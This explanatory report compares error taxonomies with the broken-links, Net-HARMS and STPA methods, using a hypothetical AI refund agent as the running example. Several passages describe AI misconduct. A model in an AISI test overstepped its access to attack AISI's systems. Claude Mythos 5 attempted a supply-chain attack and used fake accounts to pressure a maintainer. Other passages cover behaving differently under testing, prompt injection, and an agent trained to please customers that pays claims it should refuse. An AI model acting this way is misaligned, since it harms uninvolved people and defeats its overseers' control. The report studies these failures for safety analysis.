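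The distinction is harder still to apply when an agent uses access that nobody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave a model a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve because of a set-up fault. AISI reports that the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. By Reason's definition, the attempt was an error only because it failed. Calling it a violation would require evidence that the model deliberately broke a rule. On Hollnagel's list, the attempt would count as an unplanned action.

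A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when models being tested at AISI took actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the role of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, though it did not break out of anything, because AISI had deliberately left its internet access on. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

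In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. If we take that reasoning at face value, the attack was a mistake like the one in case A, where the plan suited a false picture of the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, which looks more like a violation. Models from other developers gave similar results.

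In a person, this contradiction would suggest that the talk of simulation was an excuse. With a model, it is unclear whether the reasoning or the direct answer better shows what it "believed" when it attacked, or whether it believed anything. The attack therefore can't be confidently classified as a mistake or a violation. AISI avoids this problem by defining alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. By that standard the attack was a failure, whatever the model took its targets to be.

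Analysts separate mistakes from violations mainly to find the right remedy, but an outside standard does not indicate one. They can test for the same difference, without taking a view on what the agent knows or intends, by correcting the agent's information and running the task again. The agent in case A will then refuse the refund, while the agent in case B will still pay it. The findings of Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that telling Mythos 5 its targets were real would not reliably have stopped it, so the testers needed other controls.

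Even a list that classifies errors by their outward form is hard to apply to agents that make their own plans. Bolton acknowledges that task models suit work with well-defined plans and give workers little discretion. Critics of such models prefer to describe the constraints on the work rather than its steps. If the refund agent cannot find the purchase date in the order database and takes it from the customer's receipt, it has departed from the plan without doing anything wrong. The shop would do better to check each trace against rules that apply whatever steps the agent takes, such as never refunding an item over the limit.

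All error taxonomies, including those for machines, need a standard for what counts as an error. Guo and colleagues, for example, had to use international safety standards to define a robot error. Analysts can state their standard before they start. Intention is a problem only for schemes that rely on it, such as Reason's, and for the violations in HFACS.

### Error rates when the performers are copies

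Some methods list possible errors and also estimate how likely each one is. They start from a baseline error rate for a type of task and adjust it for the working conditions. Read and colleagues report that researchers have long doubted these figures even for people, and that some advise analysts to identify potential errors without quantifying them. But the shop needs at least rough figures to decide whether a second check is worth paying for, which depends heavily on whether the two checkers fail independently.

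Suppose the shop receives 10,000 claims a year that it should refuse, and its agent wrongly approves 2% of them, or 200. The shop adds a second agent to review every approval, and this agent also wrongly approves 2% of bad claims. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, the second will approve 2% of the 200, so only 4 wrong payments will get through.

If both agents run the same model, some of their errors will have a common cause, such as a bias from training. Suppose a tenth of the first agent's errors have a common cause, the second agent repeats all of these, and their other errors are unrelated. Then 20 wrong payments get through because of the common cause, and about 3 more by chance. The table gives the result for other proportions. All the figures are invented, and each agent's overall error rate is 2% throughout.

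| Share of errors with a common cause | Wrong payments the second agent stops | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 4 |
| 10% | 177 | 23 |
| 50% | 99 | 101 |
| All | 0 | 200 |

If the two agents have just 10% of their errors in common, nearly six times as many wrong payments get through as when they have none in common. Making the model more accurate might not help much. If the developer removed every chance error but left the shared ones, 20 wrong payments would still get through. A cruder check that missed one wrong approval in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would also let 20 through. That is slightly fewer than the second agent lets through, even though the second agent is wrong far less often.

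Whether two checkers are independent depends on the cause of the error. In case B, a model from another developer might not share the first agent's tendency to please customers. In case A, that model would make the same wrong payment as the first agent if it read the same out-of-date limit. A second copy of the first agent's model could catch the error in case A if it looked up the current policy.

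Overlap between models also matters outside refunds. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which developers use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The shop could estimate the overlap between its two agents by giving both the same past claims and counting how often the second approves a claim that the first got wrong.

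A fault in a model can affect every claim at every shop that uses it at the same time, while a clerk's bad habit affects only the claims that clerk handles. People do share some errors, though. Most answer "yolk" in Reason's game, and two clerks with the same outdated handbook would both pay for the coat. Copies of a model can also behave differently from one another. Mythos 5 overstepped its task in only about a fifth of its runs, although with so few runs its true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent.

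An error rate also goes out of date when someone changes the model or its instructions. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on one political topic, and the chatbot began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A clerk's behavior would rarely change so much overnight. However, the shop can rerun thousands of test claims after every update, which it could never do with its staff.

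The results of such tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in service, and it may not if it thinks it is being tested. People tend to behave better when they think someone is testing them, as learner drivers do with an examiner in the car. An agent might do the same, but the July 2026 incident suggests that it can also behave worse, because there Mythos 5's idea that its targets were simulated accompanied an attack on real people. An error rate from testing could therefore be too low or too high. Routine refund claims probably look less like a test than a hacking exercise does, and the shop could check whether the error rate holds in service by auditing a sample of real payments.

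These problems affect any taxonomy, for people or machines, once analysts attach likelihoods to its entries, even ratings as coarse as SHERPA's low, medium and high, but not if they use it only to find out what could go wrong.

### Whether one actor is the right thing to study

The last and oldest objection is to the concept of human error itself. In 1983 Hollnagel questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon, and called for research into how people make decisions and act under varying conditions. Read and colleagues report that in 2004 Dekker and Hollnagel compared human error to a "folk model", something nobody can observe directly but that people use to explain accidents without saying how it caused them. Dekker wrote in 2006 that human error is "not an explanation of failure, it demands an explanation". Hollnagel's list of outward forms is consistent with this criticism, because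 it describes what happened and leaves the explanation to the investigator.

Read and colleagues go further and argue that some accidents involve no error. People at several levels of an organisation do their normal work, but their combined actions make the system unsafe. Case A could have happened this way. Suppose the shop's technicians copy the refund policy into the agent's records every Sunday, which is often enough for a policy that changes once a year. One Monday, a manager uses their authority to cut the refund limit with immediate effect. The agent still applies the old limit in its records, so for six days the shop pays claims it should refuse, although the technicians, the manager and the agent have all acted reasonably. An investigator using an error taxonomy would be inclined to pick one of them and label their action an error.

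Hollnagel and Dekker object to analysts treating people as components whose variability is a defect. They argue that work systems function largely because people adapt to what designers failed to foresee. A clerk might hear about the new limit from a colleague at lunch and start applying it before anyone had updated the records. Comparing the clerk's errors with the agent's would leave out the wrong payments the clerk used to prevent this way.

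Part of their contrast between people and machines is out of date. They say a machine works only if its inputs fit predefined categories, but an AI agent can read a letter however it is worded. If a customer mentioned the new 30-day limit, the agent might notice the conflict and ask the supervisor about it. Adaptability is not always an asset, though, since the model in AISI's impossible exercise was also adapting when it tried to get into the testing systems.

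Much of Read and colleagues' case concerns blame. They argue that error methods direct attention to frontline workers, that managers and courts like simple explanations, and that retraining the worker leaves the organisation unchanged. Blaming software is not unjust in the way that blaming a pilot or nurse can be, but it can still end an investigation too soon if the shop concludes that "the AI got it wrong" and only asks the developer to retrain the agent.

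Even so, Read and colleagues would keep some of the methods for use in design, although they expect more of their peers to abandon the term "human error". They credit error categories with helping investigators learn from near misses and helping designers build systems that tolerate errors. Bolton also thinks a taxonomy is compatible with the view that errors result from problems in the system. If analysts know exactly which information an operator missed, they have a good idea of where in the system to look next.

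A further reason to study the individual performer, when it is an AI model, is that many organisations may use the same model. After the July 2026 incident, AISI improved the security, containment and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Analysts who thought only about the system might have stopped there, because the danger came from combining a highly capable model with open internet access, which was standard in these tests at the time, and switching off Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. AISI also investigated the model's own failures, because people increasingly use such models for long tasks without supervision. A safer test environment protects people only from the models being tested in it, but a model's tendency to attack on flimsy grounds is present in every organisation that uses it. Knowledge about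 the model is therefore more useful than the same knowledge about one employee.

The objection applies to any taxonomy that analysts use only on one actor's steps, whether the actor is a person, a robot or an AI agent. It is weaker against categories that describe relations between actors, such as the coordination failures of van Paassen and colleagues. It also does not rule out lists, because analysts who study interactions still have to ask what could go wrong in each one. SHERPA's error modes already include "information not communicated" and "wrong information communicated".

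## How the broken-links method works

An analyst studying what could go wrong between people and machines first needs a record of who interacts with whom and what passes between them. Stanton and Harvey create this record with Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a work system as three connected networks. They then remove the connections one at a time and ask what would happen if the information each one carries did not arrive. This extension of EAST is called EAST-BL, for "broken links".

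The broken-links method is based on the idea that most accidents happen at least partly because information failed to reach someone or something that needed it. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized. Stanton and Harvey describe the accident as a failure to tell the bridge about the state of the doors, rather than looking for a crew member who made an error.

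### The three networks

Stanton and others introduced EAST in 2005 to study how teams share out work and knowledge. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science of sociotechnical systems* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) lists uses of EAST in land and naval warfare, air traffic control, railway maintenance and the emergency services.

The social network shows the agents in a work system and which of them communicate. An agent here is any person, machine or organisation that holds or passes on information, so both a database and an AI agent qualify. The task network shows the activities and how they depend on each other. The information network shows the facts and ideas that the agents use and which of these are related.

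Stanton and Harvey give only a general rule for linking two nodes, which is that some information must pass between them. Later users of the method were more specific. McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied it to an imaginary AI system that manages road traffic. They linked two tasks if one followed the other, the two happened together, the outcome of one influenced the other, or one depended on the other being complete.

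*Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach* (Lane, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) maps an illegal online market to help police find places to disrupt it. A user both reads the registration form and types into it, so that link runs both ways, while the link to a product listing runs one way because the user only reads it. Lane and colleagues linked two items of information if one influences the other or is needed to make sense of it. A product review, for example, means little without the product's name and depends partly on the price.

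The analyst then combines the three networks by marking each item of information with the agents that hold it and grouping the items by task. In the refund example, the analyst would mark the refund limit with the supervisor, the database and the AI agent, and group it under the task of finding the limit. The combined network shows which information should pass along each link.

### Breaking the links

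The whole procedure has six steps:

1. List the agents, the tasks and the items of information, using interviews, documents or recordings of the work.
2. Draw the links within each network, with arrows in the social and task networks to show which way the information goes.
3. Combine the three networks.
4. Choose a link between two agents and list every item of information that should pass along it.
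5. Suppose that one of these items does not arrive, and write down the resulting risk and a remedy. Do the same for each of the other items.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other link between agents, and then for every link between tasks.

The analysis requires little more than a spreadsheet. In McLean and colleagues' study, one analyst broke all the links and a second checked the results before the rest of the team reviewed them. In Lane and colleagues' study, four analysts began the analysis together in a one-day workshop, and one of them finished it alone. Analysts follow a set procedure to decide which question to ask next, but they have to use their imagination to answer it.

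The method does not break links in the information network. Stanton and Harvey argue that information fails only when an agent or task fails to use it or pass it on, so a broken link between two items of information would only repeat a failure that the analyst can find in one of the other networks. Case A supports this argument, since the refund agent applies an old limit only because nobody passed on the new one. But the argument also includes failures to use information, and the procedure covers only failures to communicate it, because it breaks the links and assumes that the agents at either end work properly.

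### The Hawk and the frigate

In May 1982 an Exocet missile struck the British warship HMS Sheffield, killing 20 of its crew. The crew had detected the missile too late to react. According to Stanton's lecture slides, *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, a report severely criticised the ship's training and procedures. The Royal Navy trains its gunners and radar operators by having a Hawk jet fly towards their ship low over the sea, as a missile would. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the sea precisely, so its pilots judge their height by looking at the waves.

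In 2000 a Hawk hit the sea. Nobody died, but the Navy raised the minimum height for these flights. It raised the minimum again after the government retired the Harrier jet in 2010. Navy pilots who would have flown Harriers moved to the Hawk, and they had less low-flying experience than the civilian pilots, mostly former military flyers, who had traditionally done the job. A duty holder made the second decision. Duty holders are personally accountable for keeping the risk to life as low as reasonably practicable. Britain's armed forces created the role after a Nimrod aircraft exploded in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

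Stanton and Harvey learned how the training worked from one expert, an RAF wing commander. After a first interview for an overview, two analysts interviewed him in depth. They added details from official documents, including the report on the Nimrod accident. He commented on the networks as the analysts drew them.

The social network has 7 agents and 19 links. The agents include the pilot, the duty holder, the regulator and the sea, which supplies information but receives none. The task network has 10 tasks and 12 links, and the information network has 25 items and 50 links. Breaking the 31 social and task links produced 137 risks, an average of about 4.4 per link. The table paraphrases six of them.

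| From | To | Information that does not arrive | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Pilot | Boundaries | Pilots do not know the limits of flight operations or which risks to report | Make the limits for reporting clear to pilots |
| Duty holder | Pilot | Risk severity | Pilots do not know how bad the assessed risks could be | Tell pilots about the severe risks |
| Duty holder | Pilot | Responsibility | Pilots do not know which safety duties are theirs and which are the duty holder's | Define both sets of duties |
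| Pilot | Duty holder | Near misses | Duty holder does not hear about incidents in flight | Pilots report all relevant incidents |
| Issuing the risk document | Revising the safe altitude | Risk to life | The assessment does not prompt anyone to revise the altitude | Regulators use the assessment when they change the rules |
| Flying the Hawk safely as a missile | Navy training | Altitude | The Hawk's height is too unlike a missile's for useful training | Fly at a realistic height |

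The first four rows show the kind of risk that an analysis of the pilot's actions alone would probably miss, because the duty holder never enters the cockpit. The remedies are weaker because most only restate the risk as a requirement. If pilots do not know something, for example, the remedy is that someone must tell them. This identifies a channel that needs attention but not how to make it reliable.

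The expert told Stanton and Harvey that pilots report different things to the duty holder because they disagree about what counts as a risk or a near miss. Stanton and Harvey take this as a sign that the method finds real problems. This support is weak because the same expert had given them the account they used to draw the map, and they did not compare the 137 risks with later incidents.

The finding that Stanton and Harvey stress most comes from the last two rows. Raising the Hawks' minimum altitude made the pilots safer but increased the risk to the frigate's crew in a real attack. A Hawk that flies higher is less likely to hit the sea, but it gives the crew less realistic practice against sea-skimming missiles, which appear late on radar and leave little time to respond.

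It is less clear that breaking links revealed this trade-off. Stanton and Harvey mention the harm to training when describing the background, before they draw any network, so the expert may have told them about it. The row on altitude also departs from the method's question of what happens when a link breaks. The frigate's radar does pick up the Hawk's altitude, but that altitude is wrong for a missile. The trade-off arises when the link in the row above works, because the Navy raised the altitude in response to a risk assessment that did get through. The benefit seems to have come mostly from putting the pilots and the frigate's crew on the same map, where an analyst could compare the two rows.

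### Finding the busiest agent

Stanton and Harvey also use the networks to identify the agents and tasks with the most influence. Their measure is sociometric status, which counts a node's links in both directions:

sociometric status = (links received + links sent) ÷ (number of other nodes)

The pilot has the highest status in the social network, at 1.33. With six other agents, that score requires eight links (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33). The pilot receives information from all six agents, which accounts for six links, so the other two must be outgoing. The formula also reproduces the status of 0.56 that Stanton and Harvey report for the most prominent task, flying the Hawk safely as a missile. That task has three incoming links, two outgoing links and nine other tasks in its network (5 ÷ 9 = 0.56). Stanton and Harvey call a node "key" if its status exceeds the average by more than one standard deviation.

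In the Hawk study, a link that carries one document a year counts as much as a link in constant use. Data that show how often each link is used avoid this problem. Stanton (2013), in *Representing distributed cognition in complex systems*, used transcripts of what a submarine crew said to each other to study how the submarine returns to periscope depth. According to Stanton's slides, the operations officer sent 66 messages and received 37. Stanton and Harvey note that recording people at work is slow and can disrupt the work. An AI agent's trace already contains many of its messages, so a shop could draw its map from what the agent does rather than from an expert's description.

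### The refund task as a network

The refund example has five agents: the customer, the AI agent, the database, the payment system and the supervisor. Suppose the database holds the shop's orders and policies, and the supervisor enters any policy changes. The AI agent sends information to and receives it from the customer, the payment system and the supervisor, which makes six links. The database sends information to the AI agent, and the supervisor sends information to the database, which brings the total to eight.

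The AI agent receives information from four agents and sends it to three, so its sociometric status is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. The supervisor scores 0.75, and the customer, the database and the payment system score 0.5 each. Only the AI agent is above the threshold for a key node, which is about 1.3 in this network.

The next table shows each link broken for one item of information. A full analysis would cover every item, including the purchase date and the refund limit.

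| From | To | Information that does not arrive | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | AI agent | Order number | AI agent picks the wrong order | Claim form requires an order number |
| AI agent | Customer | Decision | Customer claims again | Payment record triggers a message to the customer |
| AI agent | Payment system | Instruction to pay | Customer with a valid claim gets no money | Daily check for approved claims without a payment |
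| Payment system | AI agent | Confirmation of payment | AI agent pays again | Payment system rejects a second refund for the same item |
| AI agent | Supervisor | Record of decisions | Supervisor cannot spot wrong payments | Alert when the record is missing |
| Supervisor | AI agent | Answer to a question about an unusual claim | AI agent decides alone | AI agent holds the claim until the answer arrives |
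| Database | AI agent | Refund limit | AI agent guesses the limit | Payment system requires the limit that the AI agent read |
| Supervisor | Database | New refund limit | AI agent goes on using 60 days and pays ineligible claims | New limit takes effect only once the database holds it |

The last row covers Case A and shows where the failure began, which SHERPA would have shown only with a wider task analysis. A map already includes the supervisor and the database, and the analyst has to ask what passes between them. The table also identifies the duplicate refund, which has no entry in SHERPA's list.

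The analyst can find case A only by breaking the link from the supervisor to the database. The link from the database to the AI agent still works, because when the agent requests the limit, the database returns the old one. If the analyst broke only this second link, they would predict an agent with no limit, which is a different failure with a different remedy.

Case B does not appear in the table because no message is missing. The AI agent receives the claim, the age of the coat and the 30-day limit, and the payment system receives the agent's instruction. The failure is inside a node, since the AI agent has the information but does not act on it.

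Breaking the links in the task network comes closer to reproducing case B. If the result of comparing the coat's age with the limit does not reach the decision task, the AI agent may pay an ineligible claim. This is the same wrong payment as in case B, but it has a different cause. Making sure the result reaches the decision task would not help in case B, because the agent there already has it.

The analysis could still limit the damage. Its row on the record of decisions would lead the shop to protect that record, and a supervisor who read it would see a refund for a 45-day-old coat. So the shop might catch case B without having foreseen it, if someone is assigned to read the record.

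Adding the developer to the map would not by itself bring case B within the method's scope. The developer's measure of a good answer reached the AI agent through training, so that link worked, and the problem was what the measure rewarded. An analyst could still call the failure a missing message, because the shop never told the developer to put policy before customer satisfaction. But almost any failure can be described that way after it happens. An analyst working in advance would have to think of that particular message, because the method helps only if the message is already on the list of information.

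### False, late and hostile information

A link can work and still deliver false or harmful information. A customer might send the refund agent an altered receipt that dates the coat to last week. Another might hide an instruction in the message telling the AI agent to ignore the limit, much as an attacker could with the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant. In both cases the link from the customer to the AI agent works, so a row about a missing order number doesn't address either problem.

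Users of the method acknowledge this gap. McLean and colleagues say they considered only information that did not arrive, and recommend separate research on attacks. Lane and colleagues suggest that false information may do more harm than missing information, because it leaves people uncertain and frustrated. In his slides, Stanton repeats the claim that most accidents involve a failure to communicate information, but adds "or the communication of wrong information". He lists wrong information as a possible future development of the method.

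Information can also arrive too late. If the shop copies its policies to the AI agent only on Sundays, the agent can apply an old limit for days even though the link never breaks. A map without times cannot show this delay. Stanton's list of developments also includes models that change over time.

### One break at a time

Stanton and Harvey break the links one at a time and leave combinations to future work. But a safeguard often fails at the same time as the fault it is meant to catch. If the supervisor's new limit does not reach the database, the AI agent pays for the 45-day-old coat, but the supervisor can see this in the record of decisions and correct it. If instead the record does not reach the supervisor, there is no immediate harm as long as the AI agent pays the right claims. If both links break, the shop keeps making wrong payments and nobody notices.

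The eight refund links form 28 pairs, which an analyst could work through in a day or two. The 137 risks in the Hawk study form 9,316 pairs, and most would probably be of no interest. Analysts would need a way to choose the combinations that matter, such as pairing each failure with the checks that should catch it.

### What is missing from the map

The broken-links method gives assessors a clear stopping point, which Stanton and Harvey say existing practice lacks. The analysis ends when assessors have broken every link for every item of information. It covers only the system as drawn. Stanton and Harvey at one point describe the method as a structured way to identify all the risks in a work system, but elsewhere they accept that some connections may be missing and that it is sensible to assume the analysis is not exhaustive.

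A map can lack links because the data didn't show them or because the analysts chose to leave them out. Lane and colleagues worked from about 40 screenshots of the market, and these did not show private messages between buyers and sellers. McLean and colleagues drew only the links that involved their AI system, leaving out those between drivers and the government, for example. They acknowledge that this hid some risks. In the refund example, if a manager sets the policy and the supervisor only enters it, the eight-link map lacks the link that case A might depend on.

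AI agents add another difficulty because they can create links that nobody planned. The model in AISI's impossible hacking exercise did this through an outside internet service. A map of the intended connections would not have included that link, so an analyst could not have examined the effect of breaking it. Comparing the map with traces of the deployed agent's activity would at least reveal new links after the agent had used them.

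### No measure of likelihood

The Hawk table lists risks but does not give their likelihood or severity. To decide which of the 137 to deal with first, an assessor would have to grade them by other means, such as the Military Aviation Authority's grid.

Lane and colleagues found 802 broken links, so they added their own grading. They rated 388 as low impact, 312 as medium and 102 as high, where high meant that the break would very likely prevent a sale or disrupt the market. The ratings measure how much a break would matter if it happened, but not how often it would happen. Lane and colleagues wanted to choose links for police to break deliberately, so they needed likelihoods less than the shop does.

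Sociometric status cannot fill the gap either. In the refund example, the database is tied for the lowest status, yet case A begins on the link from the supervisor to the database. A shop that examined only the seven links of its key node, the AI agent, would miss that link.

### How far the method leaves taxonomies behind

EAST-BL in effect takes one of SHERPA's 24 error modes, "Information not communicated", and applies it to every link in a work system. Stanton and Harvey use the same phrase as the heading of the third column in their tables, although they call their method "a radical departure" from approaches based on taxonomies.

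The broken-links method changes where the analyst looks. SHERPA starts with the steps of a task, and the analyst may look no further than that task. The Hawk map includes a regulator who has no contact with the frigate, and a duty holder whose decisions affect people he may never meet. An analyst could include all of them in a task analysis, but SHERPA does not require it.

EAST-BL also does not specify which end of the link failed. SHERPA has one error mode for information the sender does not communicate and another for information the recipient does not obtain. A broken link covers both, so the analyst does not have to decide at the outset whether the supervisor forgot to enter the new limit or the database rejected the entry. This suits researchers who think error methods lead analysts to blame individuals too quickly. But the shop will need to know which happened before it can choose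 a remedy, and many of the remedies in the Hawk study put the duty back on a person, for example by requiring pilots to report more.

Analysts also still need to know how each agent behaves, because to fill in the risk column they must predict what the recipient will do without the missing information. A clerk who cannot find the refund limit will probably ask someone. The refund table is based on the assumption that the AI agent will guess, but the agent might instead refuse the claim, ask the supervisor or apply a limit from its training. An analyst who assumes that it will behave like the clerk reintroduces human psychology into the analysis without recording it. Such predictions are easier to test with software than with people. The shop can cut a link in a trial, run a hundred claims and see what the AI agent does, whereas the Navy could hardly withhold safety information from its pilots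 to find out what they would do.

To cover false and late information as well, an analyst would have to ask what happens if the item on each link is missing, wrong, incomplete or late. That list would itself be a short taxonomy, but it would describe faults in messages rather than in minds, so it would apply equally well to a clerk, a database and an AI agent. It would still miss case B, where every message is correct and on time.

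## Methods that combine a system map with failure categories

An analyst who asks whether each message on a system map could be missing, wrong, incomplete or late is combining the map with a list of failures. Two established methods are designed around this combination. Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) applies a short list of failure categories to a network of tasks. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies four kinds of unsafe command to a map of who controls what. Both cover more than messages, so they might identify the failure in case B, where every message arrived but the agent still paid because its developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

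### Net-HARMS and emergent risks

Dallat, Salmon and Goode introduced Net-HARMS in 2018 to help practitioners find risks across a whole work system, including emergent risks, which arise when other risks interact. According to Hutchinson's summary of their paper, *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, their team had earlier reviewed more than 300 risk assessments. The methods in that review typically looked no further than front-line workers such as pilots and drivers.

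Net-HARMS builds on SHERPA and has four steps:

1. Write a hierarchical task analysis of the whole job, including its design, planning and review.
2. Check each task against the failure categories and record every credible failure as a task risk, with a remedy. The analyst can also rate its likelihood and severity as low, medium or high.
3. Redraw the tasks as a network, with a link between any two that affect each other.
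4. For each task risk, ask what it would do to each linked task. Record the answer as an emergent risk, with a remedy of its own.

Dallat and colleagues adapted the categories from SHERPA's error modes. The categories cover omitting a task, mistiming it, doing it badly or doing the wrong one. They also cover missing, wrong, inadequate or late information and adverse conditions in the surroundings, but none refers to a mental process.

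The first case study was a five-day camping and rafting programme, which Dallat also describes in *More than People, Equipment and Environment*. Designing, planning and reviewing the programme gave rise to 141 task risks and 1,131 emergent risks, while running it gave rise to about 94 task risks and 232 emergent risks. An assessor who looked only at the instructors and rafts would therefore have missed most of the risks.

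Dallat and colleagues found 5.8 times as many emergent risks as task risks, which they described as sobering. The ratio partly reflects the procedure, because analysts ask a new question about every link in step 4. One task risk can become six emergent risks if its task has six links, whether or not the job is dangerous. When they compared their predictions with incident reports, the predictions included almost all the reported factors and a great many risks that the reports did not contain.

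### The refund task in Net-HARMS

Net-HARMS can also identify risks outside physical safety. Hulme and McLean used it in *Proactively identifying the risks to performance in elite sport systems* to find threats to the performance of a women's cycling team. The table shows four of the emergent risks it could identify for the refund agent if the task analysis included the work of the supervisor and the developer.

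| Task and failure | Linked task | Emergent risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor enters the new limit late | Find refund limit | Agent reads 60 days and pays ineligible claims | New limit takes effect only once the database holds it |
| Developer chooses a bad measure of a good answer | Decide whether to pay | Agent pays claims that it has correctly found to be too old | Test the agent on ineligible claims before using each version |
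| Agent decides badly and pays an ineligible claim | Collect customer ratings | Ratings rise, and the next round of tuning strengthens the habit | Leave ratings of ineligible claims out of the tuning |
| Agent decides badly and pays an ineligible claim | Review decisions | Supervisor who reads only complaints sees nothing, because the customer is happy | Review a random sample of payments |

Case A is in the first row and case B is in the second. Net-HARMS therefore identifies the wrongly set goal in two stages. Step 2 identifies the developer's bad choice as a task risk, and step 4 connects it to the payment. The last two rows show that wrong payments can have effects that hide them and even make further wrong payments more likely, which neither SHERPA nor the broken-links table showed.

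All this depends on the task analysis. If it covered only the agent's six operations, step 2 would produce an entry much like SHERPA's "wrong selection made", with no cause. Dallat and colleagues tell analysts to include design work, which makes it more likely that they will list the developer's tasks. But the shop doesn't see how the developer trains its models, and "does the task badly" is a very general prompt. It can lead the analyst to consider that the developer could choose a bad measure, but it includes no hint that customer satisfaction might be one.

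### STPA's procedure

STPA is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

In step 1, the analyst asks the system's stakeholders what they value and turns each answer into a loss, such as loss of life, of sensitive information or of customer satisfaction. The analyst then lists the hazards. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary risk assessment. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it to a city is not, because the plant's designers cannot control the wind. "Brake failure" is also excluded because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step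 because naming the obvious ones early makes it easy to overlook the others.

Step 2 is to draw the map, called a control structure. A controller is any person, organisation or machine that gives commands, and it usually receives feedback about their effect. Each controller has a process model, meaning what it takes to be true of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, meaning how it chooses its commands. For a pilot, these are a mental picture of the aircraft and a set of procedures and habits; for software, they are stored data and program rules. Unlike a broken-links map, the control structure shows authority as well as communication, but the analyst does not assume that commands will be obeyed.

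In step 3 the analyst takes each command and asks when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which they illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give the command (no braking on landing).
- It gives the command when it should not (braking during take-off).
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order (braking too long after touchdown).
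- It stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long (releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed).

They describe the four categories as "provably complete". This claim covers only the kinds of unsafe command: any command is either given or not, and one that is given has a time and sometimes a duration. The analyst may still have left a controller off the map or missed a situation in which a command would be dangerous.

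In step 4, the analyst identifies the causes, in the form of loss scenarios. The controller may have broken down, its control algorithm may be inadequate, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. In one of the handbook's examples, the anti-skid system makes the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero during landing. The brake controller therefore registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. The analyst also looks for reasons a correct command could fail to take effect, such as a faulty valve.

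STPA has some standing in aviation. *SRM Methods Overview and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, scores seven methods against seven principles of systems thinking, such as whether a method covers several levels of an organisation. Psych Safety's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* reports that only STPA and FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) satisfied all seven, while the familiar grid of severity and likelihood did not satisfy five. These scores describe what each method takes into account and don't guarantee that analysts using it find more of the real risks.

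### The refund task in STPA

The shop could list three losses: money paid out against its policy, refunds owed to customers but not paid, and customers' goodwill. The hazards would be paying ineligible claims and refusing valid ones. On the map, the supervisor controls the agent through the refund limit and other instructions, and the agent controls the payment system. The developer also controls the agent, through training, and receives customer satisfaction scores as feedback.

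The agent's main command is the instruction to pay.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Agent does not instruct payment when the claim is valid |
| Given | Agent instructs payment when the item is older than the limit |
| Wrong time or order | Agent instructs payment before the supervisor has answered a question about the claim |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a payment is a single event |

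Cases A and B share the second row because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe the actual situation at this stage and leave out what the controller believed.

Step 4 separates the two cases. In case A the agent's process model is wrong because the agent did not receive the new limit in time. In case B the process model is right and the control algorithm is at fault. The nearest match in the handbook's list of causes is "The specified control algorithm is flawed", but nobody specified this algorithm. Training produced it, and neither the shop nor the developer can read it as they could read a program's rules.

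Because the developer is on the map as a controller, the analyst can also catch case B in step 3. The developer's command is to tune the agent, and it becomes unsafe when ineligible refunds raise the satisfaction scores. In step 4, the analyst looks for what was wrong with the feedback. Leveson and Thomas mention sensors that measure the wrong conditions, or that report correct but misleading information, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked but the aircraft is still moving. Satisfaction scores are misleading in the same way, because they accurately measure something other than whether the agent's decisions are correct.

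Step 1 could reveal the problem even earlier. A shop that lists both money and goodwill as things it can lose may notice that a generous agent protects goodwill but loses money. It could then tell the developer which matters more. The list covers only what the shop values, though, so the shop would still have to find out what the developer had rewarded.

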